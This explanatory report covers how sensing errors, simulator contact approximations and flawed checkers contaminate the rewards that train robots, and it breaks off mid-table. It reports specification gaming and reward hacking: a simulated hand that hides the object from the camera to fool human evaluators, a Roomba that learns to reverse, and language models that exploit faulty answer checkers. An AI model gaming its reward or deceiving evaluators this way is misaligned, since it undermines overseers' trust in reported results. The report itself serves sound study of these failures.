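# How sensing errors and spurious correlations contaminate the rewards that train robots

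## What a reward signal is and how it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a reward signal scores the result with a number, and a learning algorithm changes the machine's behaviour so that higher scores become more likely. Roboticists like the method because they can often recognise a finished task far more easily than they can program the motions that finish it. But everything the robot learns depends on the score, which comes from cameras, force sensors, simulators or trained neural networks, any of which can be wrong.

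### One robot task

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to push a memory card into its slot on a computer motherboard. The arm starts with the card in its gripper, lines it up with the narrow openings at both ends of the slot and presses down. Slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it half inserted.

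The rule that chooses the arm's movements is the *policy*. Here it is a neural network that takes in camera images, together with the arm's readings of its own position, and puts out the next movement. One attempt at the task, from start to end, is an *execution* (many papers call it a rollout). The *reward* is 1 when the card sits fully in the slot and 0 otherwise. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

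$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the policy takes there, $r$ is the reward, $H$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, a number usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for a little less. Since this task pays only for success, a policy that maximises the sum is one that succeeds as often as possible.

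In a classical algorithm called REINFORCE, the robot runs the policy many times with some randomness in its movements. After each run, the algorithm makes the movements in that run more probable in proportion to the reward that followed them. Luo and colleagues used a more efficient algorithm, in which a second network learns to predict how much reward is still to come and the policy shifts towards actions with high predictions. Both algorithms get information about the card and the slot only through the data the robot records, and the reward is the only part of that data that indicates whether the robot did well or badly.

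The policy reached a 100% success rate after an hour and a half of practice on the physical arm, with a person occasionally taking over to correct it. A policy that only imitated human demonstrations reached 29% with the same amount of human data.

Practice on hardware takes time and wears out parts, so many teams train in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and the objects around it would move. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) reports that simulators can now run large batches of executions in parallel on graphics processors, but that arbitrary choices of observations, actions and rewards do not generally produce a useful policy. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a four-legged robot walked in an indoor imitation of the lunar surface after training in a simple simulation. Its designers used domain randomisation,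 which means they varied the simulated conditions, sensors and dynamics during training so that the policy would not depend on any one version of them. Training can also start in simulation and continue on the physical robot. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) examined this approach in more than 100 training runs on three kinds of robot and found that some widely used default settings can do harm.

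### The path from event to number

In the memory card task, cameras photograph the slot after the robot inserts the card. A neural network classifier, which the team trained beforehand for this purpose alone, takes the images and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The learning algorithm stores the reward with the images and movements that led to it, then uses the stored data to update the policy.

A simulator can calculate a reward without a camera, because the program already holds the exact position of every object. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team despite the names, trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and counted a success when the simulator's record showed the drawer at least 54 mm open. The team also trained policies on the output of Robometer, a *reward model*, which is a learned function that replaces a hand-written reward. Robometer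 takes eight images of the execution and a written instruction, and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded. Training in simulation therefore does not guarantee an accurate reward, since a designer may choose to score simulated executions with the same fallible kind of estimate that a physical robot would need.

| Stage | Memory card, on hardware | Drawer, in simulation | Error that can enter |
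|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The card enters the slot | The drawer slides open | The event that earns reward is not the outcome the designers wanted, or could not happen outside the simulator |
| Sensing | Cameras photograph the slot | The program reads the drawer's position or draws images of it | The sensor misses the event or responds to something else |
| Scoring | The classifier returns 1 or 0 | A formula checks for 54 mm, or Robometer scores the images | The formula has a bug, or the reward model relies on a spurious correlation |
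| Learning | The algorithm stores the score and updates the policy | The same | The score reaches the wrong step, or the algorithm overestimates the reward still to come |

Accuracy alone is a limited measure of how well a classifier, such as the one for the memory card task, assigns rewards. Luo and colleagues typically collected 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which took about five minutes, and their classifiers generally passed 95% accuracy on evaluation data. If that data had the same proportions, a classifier that always answered "failure" would score 83%. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish false negatives, which withhold reward from a good execution, from false positives, which reward a bad one and so teach the policy to repeat it. The team collected extra examples of both kinds of error when a classifier needed them. They also found that when a person repeatedly took over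 for long stretches that ended in success, the learning algorithm came to overestimate future reward, and training could become unstable.

These faults can look alike, because in each case the policy does something odd while the score looks good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose examples include a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task, gives separate diagnostic questions for reward hacking, simulator bugs and observation bugs. It also advises developers to log measures of real task performance separately from the training reward. This is easy in a simulator, but on hardware a person often has to record the results by hand.

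### True and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the problem a notation that later work still uses. They write a dot over the true quantity and a hat over the observed one. The *true reward* $\dot R(s)$ is what state $s$ deserves by the designers' intention, on a scale from 0 to 1. The *observed reward* $\hat R(s)$ is what the learning algorithm receives. A corruption function $C$ connects them:

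$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

The subscript matters most because it allows the distortion to differ from state to state, and a robot's actions determine which states it visits.

Their example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it full reward. $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the true reward unchanged in states where the sensor works. Suppose that cleaning the kitchen has a true reward of 0.8 and standing in the shower has a true reward of 0. The learning algorithm receives 0.8 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower, so a robot that learns well from those numbers will end up in the shower. No part of the learning algorithm has failed, and better learning would get the robot there sooner.

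Everitt and colleagues rejected the convenient assumption that observed reward always stays within some small $\varepsilon$ of true reward, because in all their examples a state with little or no true reward can have a high observed reward. Their theorems show that, without further information, a learner cannot tell which states these are, so it cannot simply discount them.

The shower robot is a thought experiment, but *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a similar failure in simulation. The experimenters modelled a sensor malfunction on real failures of inertial measurement units, the motion sensors in legged robots. Whenever the total contact force on the simulated agent exceeded 400 while it moved forward faster than 3.5 (both in the simulator's units), the malfunction added ten times the contact force to the observed reward, a bonus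 of more than 4,000. The true reward excluded this bonus. A standard learning algorithm that received the bonus ended with less true reward than a comparison agent that never received it.

### Random noise and systematic error

Every sensor is a little noisy, and most reinforcement learning methods allow for that. Random noise differs from the shower in that it falls on all behaviours alike. Take a cleaning robot with invented numbers. A full sweep of the room has a true reward of 0.7, which the robot's camera measures correctly. A quick pass over a sunlit patch of floor leaves dirt behind and has a true reward of 0.4. Six executions of the quick pass might produce these observed rewards:

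| Kind of error | Observed rewards | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the camera | 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Glare that always hides the dirt | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 |

Random noise makes single scores misleading, but the full sweep still correctly scores higher than the quick pass on average. When glare causes the error, however, the quick pass scores higher no matter how often the robot tries it, and more practice reinforces the wrong ranking.

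Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove both halves of this for REINFORCE. The algorithm estimates a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that reward rises. If each observed reward equals the true one plus independent noise with an average of zero, the estimated gradient $\tilde g$ is still correct on average, and the extra scatter that the noise adds is at most a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of executions. If the observed reward instead carries a bias $b(s,a)$ that depends on the state and the action, the expected squared distance from the correct gradient $g$ is

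$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde g - g\|^2 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\tilde g^{(1)}\big] + \|\nabla_\theta B(\theta)\|^2 .$$

Here $\tilde g^{(1)}$ is the estimate from a single execution, and $B(\theta)$ is the average total bias per execution, discounted like the reward. More executions shrink the first term but do not change the second.

The second term contains the gradient of $B$ rather than $B$ itself, so a systematic error distorts training when the policy can change how much of that error an execution collects. If executions have a fixed length, a camera that adds 0.2 to the reward at every step adds the same total to every policy's reward. The gradient of that total is zero, and training proceeds as if the camera were accurate. Glare on one patch of floor can distort training because the robot can spend more time there.

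When rewards are only 0 or 1, the noise cannot average zero for either failures or successes, because a wrong score for a failure is always too high and a wrong score for a success is always too low. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018), which gives sensors as an example of a noisy source of reward, corrects for this bias by estimating how often each true reward turns into each observed one. Even without a correction, random errors of this kind can leave successes with a higher average reward than failures. If a checker wrongly accepts 10% of failures and wrongly rejects 20% of successes, regardless of anything else about them, failures average 0.1 and successes 0.8. Learning slows because the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.7.

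The clearest experimental comparison of random and systematic reward errors comes from language models. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, for a given true reward, it does not depend on the question or the answer, and systematic if it does. They trained language models on arithmetic using a checker with deliberate faults. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final performance. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code with arbitrary results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such checkers, reports that this model answered 0.6% of questions correctly, against 85.6% after training with a sound checker. A checker that accepted any answer containing "Certainly" left the model at 64.3%, since a model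 can open with that word and still do the sum.

Those percentages will not carry over to robot arms, but the distinction should, because it does not depend on what kind of machine is learning. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They also report that random errors can still do harm. In one set of fixed-length experiments, such errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, although part of that drop may reflect how the experimenters set up the training. Averaging out random errors requires repetition, and each repetition on a physical robot takes real time.

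### A bad objective and a bad measurement

A reward can go wrong even when no sensor is faulty. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

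The game counted those targets correctly, but its designers chose to reward targets when they wanted a finished race. In the shower, the choice of what to reward may be perfectly good, but the measurement fails. Everitt and colleagues treat both as reward corruption, which is right in their notation because $C$ raises the observed reward on the boat's loop far above a true reward of zero. The learning algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases either. An engineer has to, because a waterproof sensor fixes the house robot's problem, while no sensor would have helped the boat.

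This report covers sound objectives that are measured badly. These are not always easy to distinguish from flawed objectives, particularly with reward models. In the *CriticHack* drawer task, Robometer can give a high score to a robot that opens the upper drawer when the instruction named the middle one. The instruction was fine but the score was wrong, so this counts as bad measurement, even though no sensor malfunctioned.

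This report calls an observed reward "contaminated" if it departs systematically from the true reward because anything other than the intended outcome affects it. Related terms in the literature, which vary in scope, include corrupted reward, reward misidentification, model exploitation and reward hacking. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a narrower term, reward tampering, for an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward, including the information that process receives. A reward signal can be contaminated without reward hacking, which is a behaviour. For example, a camera may misjudge a sunlit patch of floor for months before any policy learns to stay there.

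## Sensors that miss the event or respond to something else

A hobbyist who posts as Custard Smingleigh connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to teach it to get around without bumping into things. The reward rose with speed and fell whenever something pressed the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers at the back.

The story appears in Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), a list of AI systems that met their stated objective without producing the intended result. A copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, gives only a tweet as the original source. The story is an anecdote, with no paper or published data behind it. It is plausible, though, because early Roombas had a touch sensor in the plastic front bumper, according to Explain that Stuff's *Roomba*.

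### A bumper on one side

A hypothetical example shows why reversing would increase the reward. The reward at each step is the robot's speed in metres per second, minus 5 for every bumper press. If the bumper registers every collision, a robot that drives at 0.3 m/s and hits something once in 20 steps earns 0.3 per step for speed but loses an average of 0.25 to collisions. In reverse, it hits things just as often but loses nothing, because the bumper doesn't register those collisions.

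| Behaviour | Speed (m/s) | Collisions | Reward if every collision counted | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, forwards | 0.3 | 1 in 20 steps | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fast, backwards | 0.3 | 1 in 20 steps | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Careful, forwards | 0.2 | 1 in 100 steps | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Careful, backwards | 0.2 | 1 in 100 steps | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The hobbyist wanted careful driving, and a reward based on a complete count of collisions would have favoured it. The observed reward instead ranks fast reversing highest. The bumper works as its makers intended, and every press it reports is real. The error arises because the bumper doesn't cover the back of the robot, and the policy can choose to drive backwards.

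Wider bumper coverage would help even if it missed some collisions. If a rear bumper registers a fraction $p$ of collisions, fast reversing earns $0.3 - 0.25p$ and careful reversing earns $0.2 - 0.05p$, so careful reversing earns more reward once $p$ exceeds one half. The robot would still prefer to go backwards until $p$ reached 1, but it would hit the furniture far less often. A simpler fix is to forbid reverse gear during training, although a vacuum cleaner that cannot reverse will get stuck in corners. Neither change helps with collisions that no bumper can detect, such as when a shelf catches the top of the robot.

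Bumpers can also register collisions that never happened. In *Roomba with stuck bumper sensor* (2010), lint had drifted into the light beam that the front bumper interrupts when pushed. The robot kept backing up and turning away from a nonexistent obstacle until its owner took off the bumper cover and vacuumed out the hole.

That robot was not learning from a reward, but the invented example above shows what such a fault could do. If the bumper always reads "pressed", the robot receives a penalty of 5 at every step, whatever it does. In executions of fixed length, a constant penalty would do no harm by itself, but the stuck bumper can no longer register a real collision. Fast driving now earns −4.7 per step and careful driving −4.8, so training rewards speed alone. If the robot can end an execution early, perhaps by returning to its charging dock, the best policy is to do so immediately.

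Errors in collision detection can have effects well beyond the moment they occur. AIhub's *BADGR* (2020) describes a ground robot from Berkeley that learns from its own recorded driving. A person writes a short program that labels events such as collisions in the recordings, and a neural network learns to predict those events from the current camera image and a planned series of actions. The user defines a reward function for the task.

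The method is attractive because the code can label all existing and future data with no further human effort. But if the code fails to detect a type of collision, the labels will omit it, and the network will learn to predict safe passage where such collisions happen, however much more driving data is collected. An engineer who finds the fault can rewrite the code and relabel the old recordings, but only if some sensor registered a trace of the collision, such as a jolt or a sudden stop.

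### One camera and a hidden object

A camera pointed the right way may still miss the event if something blocks its view. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a report on joint work with DeepMind, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping.

In this experiment, people rather than a sensor or formula decided whether a grasp had succeeded. They watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The algorithm fitted a reward function to their choices, trained the policy on it, and then collected more comparisons. An evaluator's mistake therefore entered the reward function and, through it, the policy.

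The mistake is easy to make because of how a camera forms an image. In the simplest model, a point at horizontal position $X$, height $Y$ and distance $Z$ from the camera appears in the image at

$$\left(\frac{fX}{Z},\ \frac{fY}{Z}\right),$$

where $f$ is the focal length. Doubling $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ together leaves the image point where it was. Every point along one line of sight lands on the same spot, and the image does not record how far away it was. Fingers that hover in front of a ball can cover the same part of the picture as fingers that hold it.

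Apparent size is a weak cue to distance at this range. If the ball is 1 m from the camera and the hand hovers 10 cm closer, the hand looks about 11% larger than it would at the ball. A person watching a brief clip of an unfamiliar simulated hand could easily overlook the difference, especially because the hand's outline also changes when it turns or closes. The fingertips, where contact would be visible, may be out of sight whether the hand is at the ball or in front of it.

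Evaluators approved of movements that put the hand in front of the object, so training made those movements more frequent. This would have happened even if nothing in the policy represented a camera or a person. OpenAI writes of policies that "trick the evaluators", which suggests a plan, but training can produce this behavior without one.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) recommends more human feedback to correct a reward model that a policy has begun to exploit. This works when the evaluator can tell a real success from a false one. With the hovering hand, another hundred comparisons from the same camera might only have confirmed the error. The algorithm asked people about the clips whose ranking it was least certain of, and an evaluator who makes the same mistake every time creates little uncertainty. People also saw only a small part of what the policy did.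 For a different task, a simulated backflip, OpenAI reports that people spent less than an hour judging, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience.

The researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene, which gave evaluators a fixed reference for the hand's position and made depth easier to judge. OpenAI says this addressed the problem, but doesn't report how many grasps were misjudged before or after. Such lines help evaluators see where the hand is, but not whether the fingers have closed firmly enough to lift anything.

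A second camera at the side would show the 10 cm gap between the hand and the ball, but the policy controls the arm, which can block both views. On a physical robot, the cameras must also stay in position relative to each other, or they will disagree for reasons unrelated to the grasp. A stricter test is to require the robot to lift the ball and hold it off the table for a few seconds, which a hovering hand can't do. Learned judges that score images from a single camera can also mistake a hovering hand for a grasp.

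### Signals from outside the task

Sometimes a sensor responds to something that has nothing to do with the task. *My robot vacuum cleaner is afraid of sunshine* (2021) describes a £130 robot cleaner that sat still in a patch of sunlight while its app reported an abnormal "cliff", the warning meant to keep it from driving off a step. It did not move until its owner nudged it into the shade. At other times it followed the edge of a shadow as if it were a wall. This cleaner did not learn from rewards, but a robot penalized for each cliff warning would learn to avoid sunlit floor and would leave the dirt there.

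The best-documented cases of a search exploiting such influences come from electronics. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex began to design circuits with genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm starts with random designs, tests each one, and produces the next generation by combining and slightly altering the designs that scored best. The score, called fitness, has the same role as reward because whatever raises it becomes more common. Each test ran the circuit on physical hardware, so its fitness was measured with physical instruments in an actual room.

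Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Layzell built a board on which computer-controlled switches could connect ten transistors in a vast number of ways. He wanted a frequency of 25 kHz without the capacitors that normally set the timing. The fitness score was

$$
\text{fitness} =
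\begin{cases}
a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\big(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\big) & \text{if } f > 60\ \text{Hz},\\[2mm]
a & \text{if } f \le 60\ \text{Hz}.
\end{cases}
$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the output and $f$ is its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, and $k$ is a constant. The term in round brackets is largest when the frequency matches the target. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency, $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$, equals 1 when the frequency is constant and falls as it varies more.

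The term $a$ rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell had tried rewarding only the frequency and amplitude of genuine oscillation, but a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so the search had nothing to build on. Rewarding any strong output gave the search a starting point, but it also rewarded amplifiers.

Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also had high fitness, but an oscilloscope, which plots a signal over time, showed weak outputs of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were picking up radio signals from nearby computers and amplifying them, rather than oscillating themselves. The circuit board's copper tracks served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with an extremely high resistance.

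The score did not reveal them because all 20 samples were taken within 2 milliseconds. A 25 kHz signal completes 50 cycles in that time, and a radio signal could stay steady that long even if it drifted soon afterwards. The instrument that measured frequency responded to anything above 10 millivolts, and the weak signals could exceed that. A higher threshold would have excluded them, but it might also have denied credit to the weak early circuits that the search needed to build on.

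Layzell had anticipated interference from mains electricity but not from the computers. British mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz, so he set the formula's limit at 60 Hz to prevent a circuit from earning frequency points by picking up mains hum. Krakovna and colleagues trace many failures of this kind to assumptions that never occurred to the designer.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, had a more successful result that depended on its surroundings in another way. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose many small logic cells a computer can reconnect at will. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone with 100 cells, no clock and no outside components. Each candidate heard five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while an instrument called an integrator added up the output voltage. The fitness was

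$$
F = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right| ,
$$

where $i_t$ is the integrator's reading at the end of burst $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts. A circuit scores well if its output is high for one tone and low for the other.

The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ correct a measurement error. A circuit that merely passes its input through to its output cannot tell the tones apart and should score zero. With equal constants it scored more than zero, because the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. This gave useless circuits an advantage. Thompson measured the effect and chose constants that cancelled it. They differ by only about 0.7%, so a very small systematic error had been enough to trap the search. Robot scoring systems can be tested in a similar way, by running a policy that is certain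 to fail and checking whether it earns any reward.

By generation 5,000 the best circuit appeared to discriminate perfectly. To find out how, Thompson fixed cells at constant values one after another and checked whether performance suffered. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. A few of those had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, much worse in one case. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

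In later tests, the same configuration performed worse on a second chip of the same model, and heating or cooling the chip shifted the frequencies between which it discriminated. The fitness score was accurate for the original chip at its usual temperature, where the circuit really did the task. It is misleading only if read as a score for the design on any chip at any temperature. The evolved radio had a worse fault because it was never an oscillator.

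One remedy is to control the surroundings. Moving or shielding the computers, for example, would have eliminated the radio signals. But experimenters can control only the influences they have identified, and even those imperfectly. Some of Layzell's working oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains. Holding conditions constant can also encourage designs that depend on them. If a chip's temperature never changes during the search, the search does not penalize candidates that rely on that temperature.

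Changing the test site has the opposite effect. A circuit tested on several chips, in a cold room and a warm one, scores well only if it works on every chip and at both temperatures. Bird and Layzell compare this to organisms, which tend to specialise where conditions hardly vary. Domain randomisation in robot simulators, which the space robotics team used, is based on the same idea. But a new site helps only if it lacks the influence the circuit relies on, so the evolved radio might still have scored well in another laboratory full of computers.

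Repeated tests also take time. Thompson's experiment tested 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations, at about five seconds per circuit. This took more than 14 days of testing, and the whole experiment lasted two to three weeks. Testing each circuit on ten chips in parallel would have required more equipment but little extra time. Testing each one on a single chip at ten temperatures in turn would have taken about five months. Robot training involves the same trade-off between equipment and time, but most attempts at a physical task take longer than five seconds.

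### Estimated speed, position and force

A bumper switch registers a press directly. Many of the quantities in a robot's reward have no such switch, and a program has to work them out from other readings, a process called state estimation. Speed is a common example. A wheeled robot can calculate its speed by multiplying the radius of its wheels, $\rho$, by their rate of rotation, $\omega$. If the wheels slip, the true speed is

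$$v = (1 - s)\,\rho\,\omega ,$$

where $s$ is the share of the wheels' motion that the slip wastes. The estimate is accurate when $s$ is 0. When the robot pushes against a sofa with its wheels spinning, $s$ is 1 and the estimate is entirely wrong.

Similarly, the home-made vacuum cleaner in *I Built a Terrible Roomba* could not tell whether it was driving down a long hallway or stuck against the couch. Its only sensor was a sonar that worked reliably up to about a foot ahead, and soft furniture muffled the echo. The motors gave no feedback when they stalled.

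The Roomba's builder did not train it by reward, but if a program applied the invented reward and inferred speed from slipping wheels or from the commands it sent to the motors, a robot that backed into a sofa and kept pushing would earn 0.30 per step. A robot crossing the room would earn the same amount. This would happen because the Roomba has no rear bumper to register the contact and its inferred speed would not fall to zero.

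Commercial Roombas use a small unpowered wheel at the front to help detect when they are stuck. The wheel is half black and half white, and an optical sensor detects the alternating colours as it rolls. If the powered wheels turn but the small wheel does not, the robot is probably stuck. Hair wound around the small wheel could produce the same reading while the robot is moving freely.

Speed and position estimates from motion sensors drift because constant errors accumulate. An accelerometer measures changes in speed, and a program adds these up to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get position. With a constant error of 0.02 m/s², the estimated speed is wrong by 0.2 m/s after ten seconds and the position by a metre. A policy can exploit this if the drift depends on how the robot moves, for instance when a stamping gait shakes the sensor and raises the estimated speed. The simulated malfunction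 described earlier, which gave a large bonus for hard contact at speed, was an extreme version of this.

Force and touch readings are also ambiguous. A fingertip sensor can measure as much pressure when the robot presses on the table as when it grips a cup, so a reward for fingertip pressure would need some evidence that the pressure came from the cup.

A reward computed from tracked positions can be wrong because of the tracker or because of the formula. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It turned the red block upside down instead. The position reading was correct, so a better tracker would not have helped. The designers had chosen the wrong quantity to reward. If a physical arm tilted a block until a camera overestimated its height, the error would be in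 the tracker.

Documented cases of a physical robot learning to exploit one of these errors are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists an older case that comes close, a 2004 experiment by Vamplew with a Lego robot that could turn left, turn right or move forward. The robot received reward for staying on a marked track. It learned to move backwards along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, so it never had to follow the curve ahead.

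The robot's sensors could detect whether it was on the track, but they were too limited to support a reward based on its position along the track. An extra reward for choosing to move forward closed the loophole, but relied on the new assumption that the robot would move when commanded to. Because the reward was for the command, a Lego robot pressed against a wall could collect it indefinitely without moving.

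State estimation errors may corrupt rewards more often than the few reported cases suggest. Many teams train in simulators that provide the exact speed and position, so these errors occur only if the team adds them. A team that notices a drifting estimate in the laboratory may also fix it and publish only the repaired system. There are good physical reasons to expect these failures, but so far almost no measurements of how often they occur.

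### How much a second sensor helps

For most of these problems, engineers would try redundancy, measuring the same event with more than one sensor. How much this helps depends on how the reward combines the readings and whether the sensors fail for the same reasons. Suppose a robot has to insert a plug, and a camera and a force sensor each judge whether it succeeded. Each sensor wrongly accepts 5% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes. These rates are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to others.

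| Rule for giving the reward | Failures rewarded | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor decides | 5% | 10% |
| Both must report success, independent errors | 0.25% | 19% |
| Either may report success, independent errors | 9.75% | 1% |
| Both must report success, but four fifths of false acceptances have a shared cause | about 4% | 19% |

Requiring the sensors to agree before giving a reward cuts false positives to a twentieth but nearly doubles the number of good executions that go unrewarded. This is usually worthwhile because false positives do more harm. Penalties, such as the Roomba's for collisions, should instead apply if any sensor registers contact, although lint in a single sensor will then penalize the robot when it hasn't hit anything.

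The last row matters most in practice. If a half-inserted plug looks right on camera and also produces the expected force, adding a force sensor removes almost none of the false positives. Similarly, glare can affect two identical side-by-side cameras in the same way, and a second optical cliff sensor would sit in the same patch of sunlight as the first. Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to share a fault. Everitt and colleagues argue formally for judging a state from several vantage points, but an engineer still has to find ones whose errors differ.

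The 4% applies only to one policy's executions before further training, and training changes which executions occur. If the policy can reliably reach the half-inserted position, that position will become more common, and the share of failures that earn reward will rise. A shared fault that nobody sees in a thousand ordinary attempts can therefore dominate after further training.

This is a reason to leave one instrument out of the reward. Layzell was able to discover the evolved radio with his oscilloscope because the fitness score did not use it, so the search did not select for signals that looked right on its screen. The oscilloscope could still affect the circuits, however. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that used the attached oscilloscope as an electrical path to ground and stopped working when he unplugged it.

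## Collision and contact errors in physics simulators

A simulated robot has no lint in its bumper or glare in its camera unless a programmer adds them. But the simulator has to calculate the positions used in the reward formula, and its calculations are least reliable when objects touch. If the simulator lets a peg sink into solid metal, the formula will accurately score a position that no real peg could reach.

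### How a simulator handles contact

A physics simulator advances in short time steps. In each step it searches for objects that touch or overlap, computes the forces between them and then moves everything. The search usually starts with a rough test, which puts a box around each object and discards any pair whose boxes are apart. A slower test on the remaining pairs finds the points of contact, the depth of any overlap and the direction that separates the objects. For an object of mass $m$, a common way to finish a step of length $h$ is

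$$v_{t+h} = v_t + \frac{h}{m}\,(f_{\text{ext}} + f_{\text{contact}}), \qquad x_{t+h} = x_t + h\,v_{t+h},$$

where $v$ is velocity, $x$ is position, and $f_{\text{ext}}$ covers gravity, motors and any other force from outside the contact.

The hard part is $f_{\text{contact}}$. If $g$ is the gap between two rigid surfaces and $\lambda$ is the force that pushes them apart, then

$$g \ge 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad g\,\lambda = 0 .$$

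In words, the gap can't be negative, contact can push but not pull, and the force acts only when the gap has closed. Friction adds conditions that link the sideways force to $\lambda$ and to the direction of sliding. Together, these conditions form a nonlinear complementarity problem, which is slow to solve accurately. *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a study of robotic assembly, reports that accurately simulating complicated parts can require 1,000 to 10,000 contacts for a single pair of objects, with such a problem to solve at each contact. Reinforcement learning may need millions of steps, so simulators use approximations to save time.

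As a shortcut, many programs split a hollow part into convex pieces, which have no hollows, because collision tests run fastest on convex shapes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Midas*, tried to simulate the insertion of a USB stick with Bullet, a widely used physics engine. Even with a fine split, the stick would not go into the port. Bullet also kept a 1 mm margin around objects, which the team could not adjust. A 5 mm beam went into a 10 mm notch, but a 9 mm beam did not. With errors like these, a good execution goes unrewarded, which slows learning but gives the policy nothing to exploit.

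Soft contact is riskier. *CLASH* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that many engines replace the strict rule with a spring-like force that pushes objects apart only once they overlap. If the force is $k$ times the depth of the overlap and $k$ is 10,000 newtons per metre, a 1 kg part at rest on a table sinks about 1 mm into it. A robot that presses on the part with 50 newtons drives it about 6 mm deep. A stiffer spring reduces the overlap, but the update above becomes unstable unless $h$ is less than $2\sqrt{m/k}$. For this part the limit is 20 milliseconds, and a spring 100 times stiffer lowers it to 2 milliseconds, so the simulation needs ten times as many steps.

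Engines also save time when they solve for contact forces. They typically improve an approximate answer in repeated passes and stop after a fixed number. If each pass removes 30% of the remaining overlap, a 2 mm overlap shrinks to about 0.5 mm after four passes and to less than 0.002 mm after 20. Half a millimetre hardly affects a simulated walking robot, but it is close to the 0.5 to 0.6 mm of clearance that Tang and colleagues' pegs had in their holes.

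### Passing through a wall

Most overlap tests check only where objects are at each step. A part moving at 2 m/s in a simulation with 60 steps a second travels 33 mm per step, so it can be in front of a 10 mm thick wall at one step and behind it at the next. The test finds no overlap at either step, so the engine computes no force and the part passes through the wall, an error programmers call tunnelling.

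The thickness of the part matters too. A flat part 5 mm thick overlaps a 10 mm wall during 15 mm of its travel. If it moves 33 mm per step from a random starting distance, the simulator will miss the collision in 55% of attempts. A 50 mm peg moving lengthwise at the same speed will always be detected, but it can still end up on the wrong side of the wall. Suppose one step carries its tip 33 mm past the front of the wall. The engine can then separate the two by moving the peg back 33 mm or forward 27 mm. If it uses the shorter move, it will push the peg through the wall.

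More steps reduce the problem in proportion:

| Steps per second | Travel per step at 2 m/s | Travel per step at 0.05 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33 mm | 0.83 mm |
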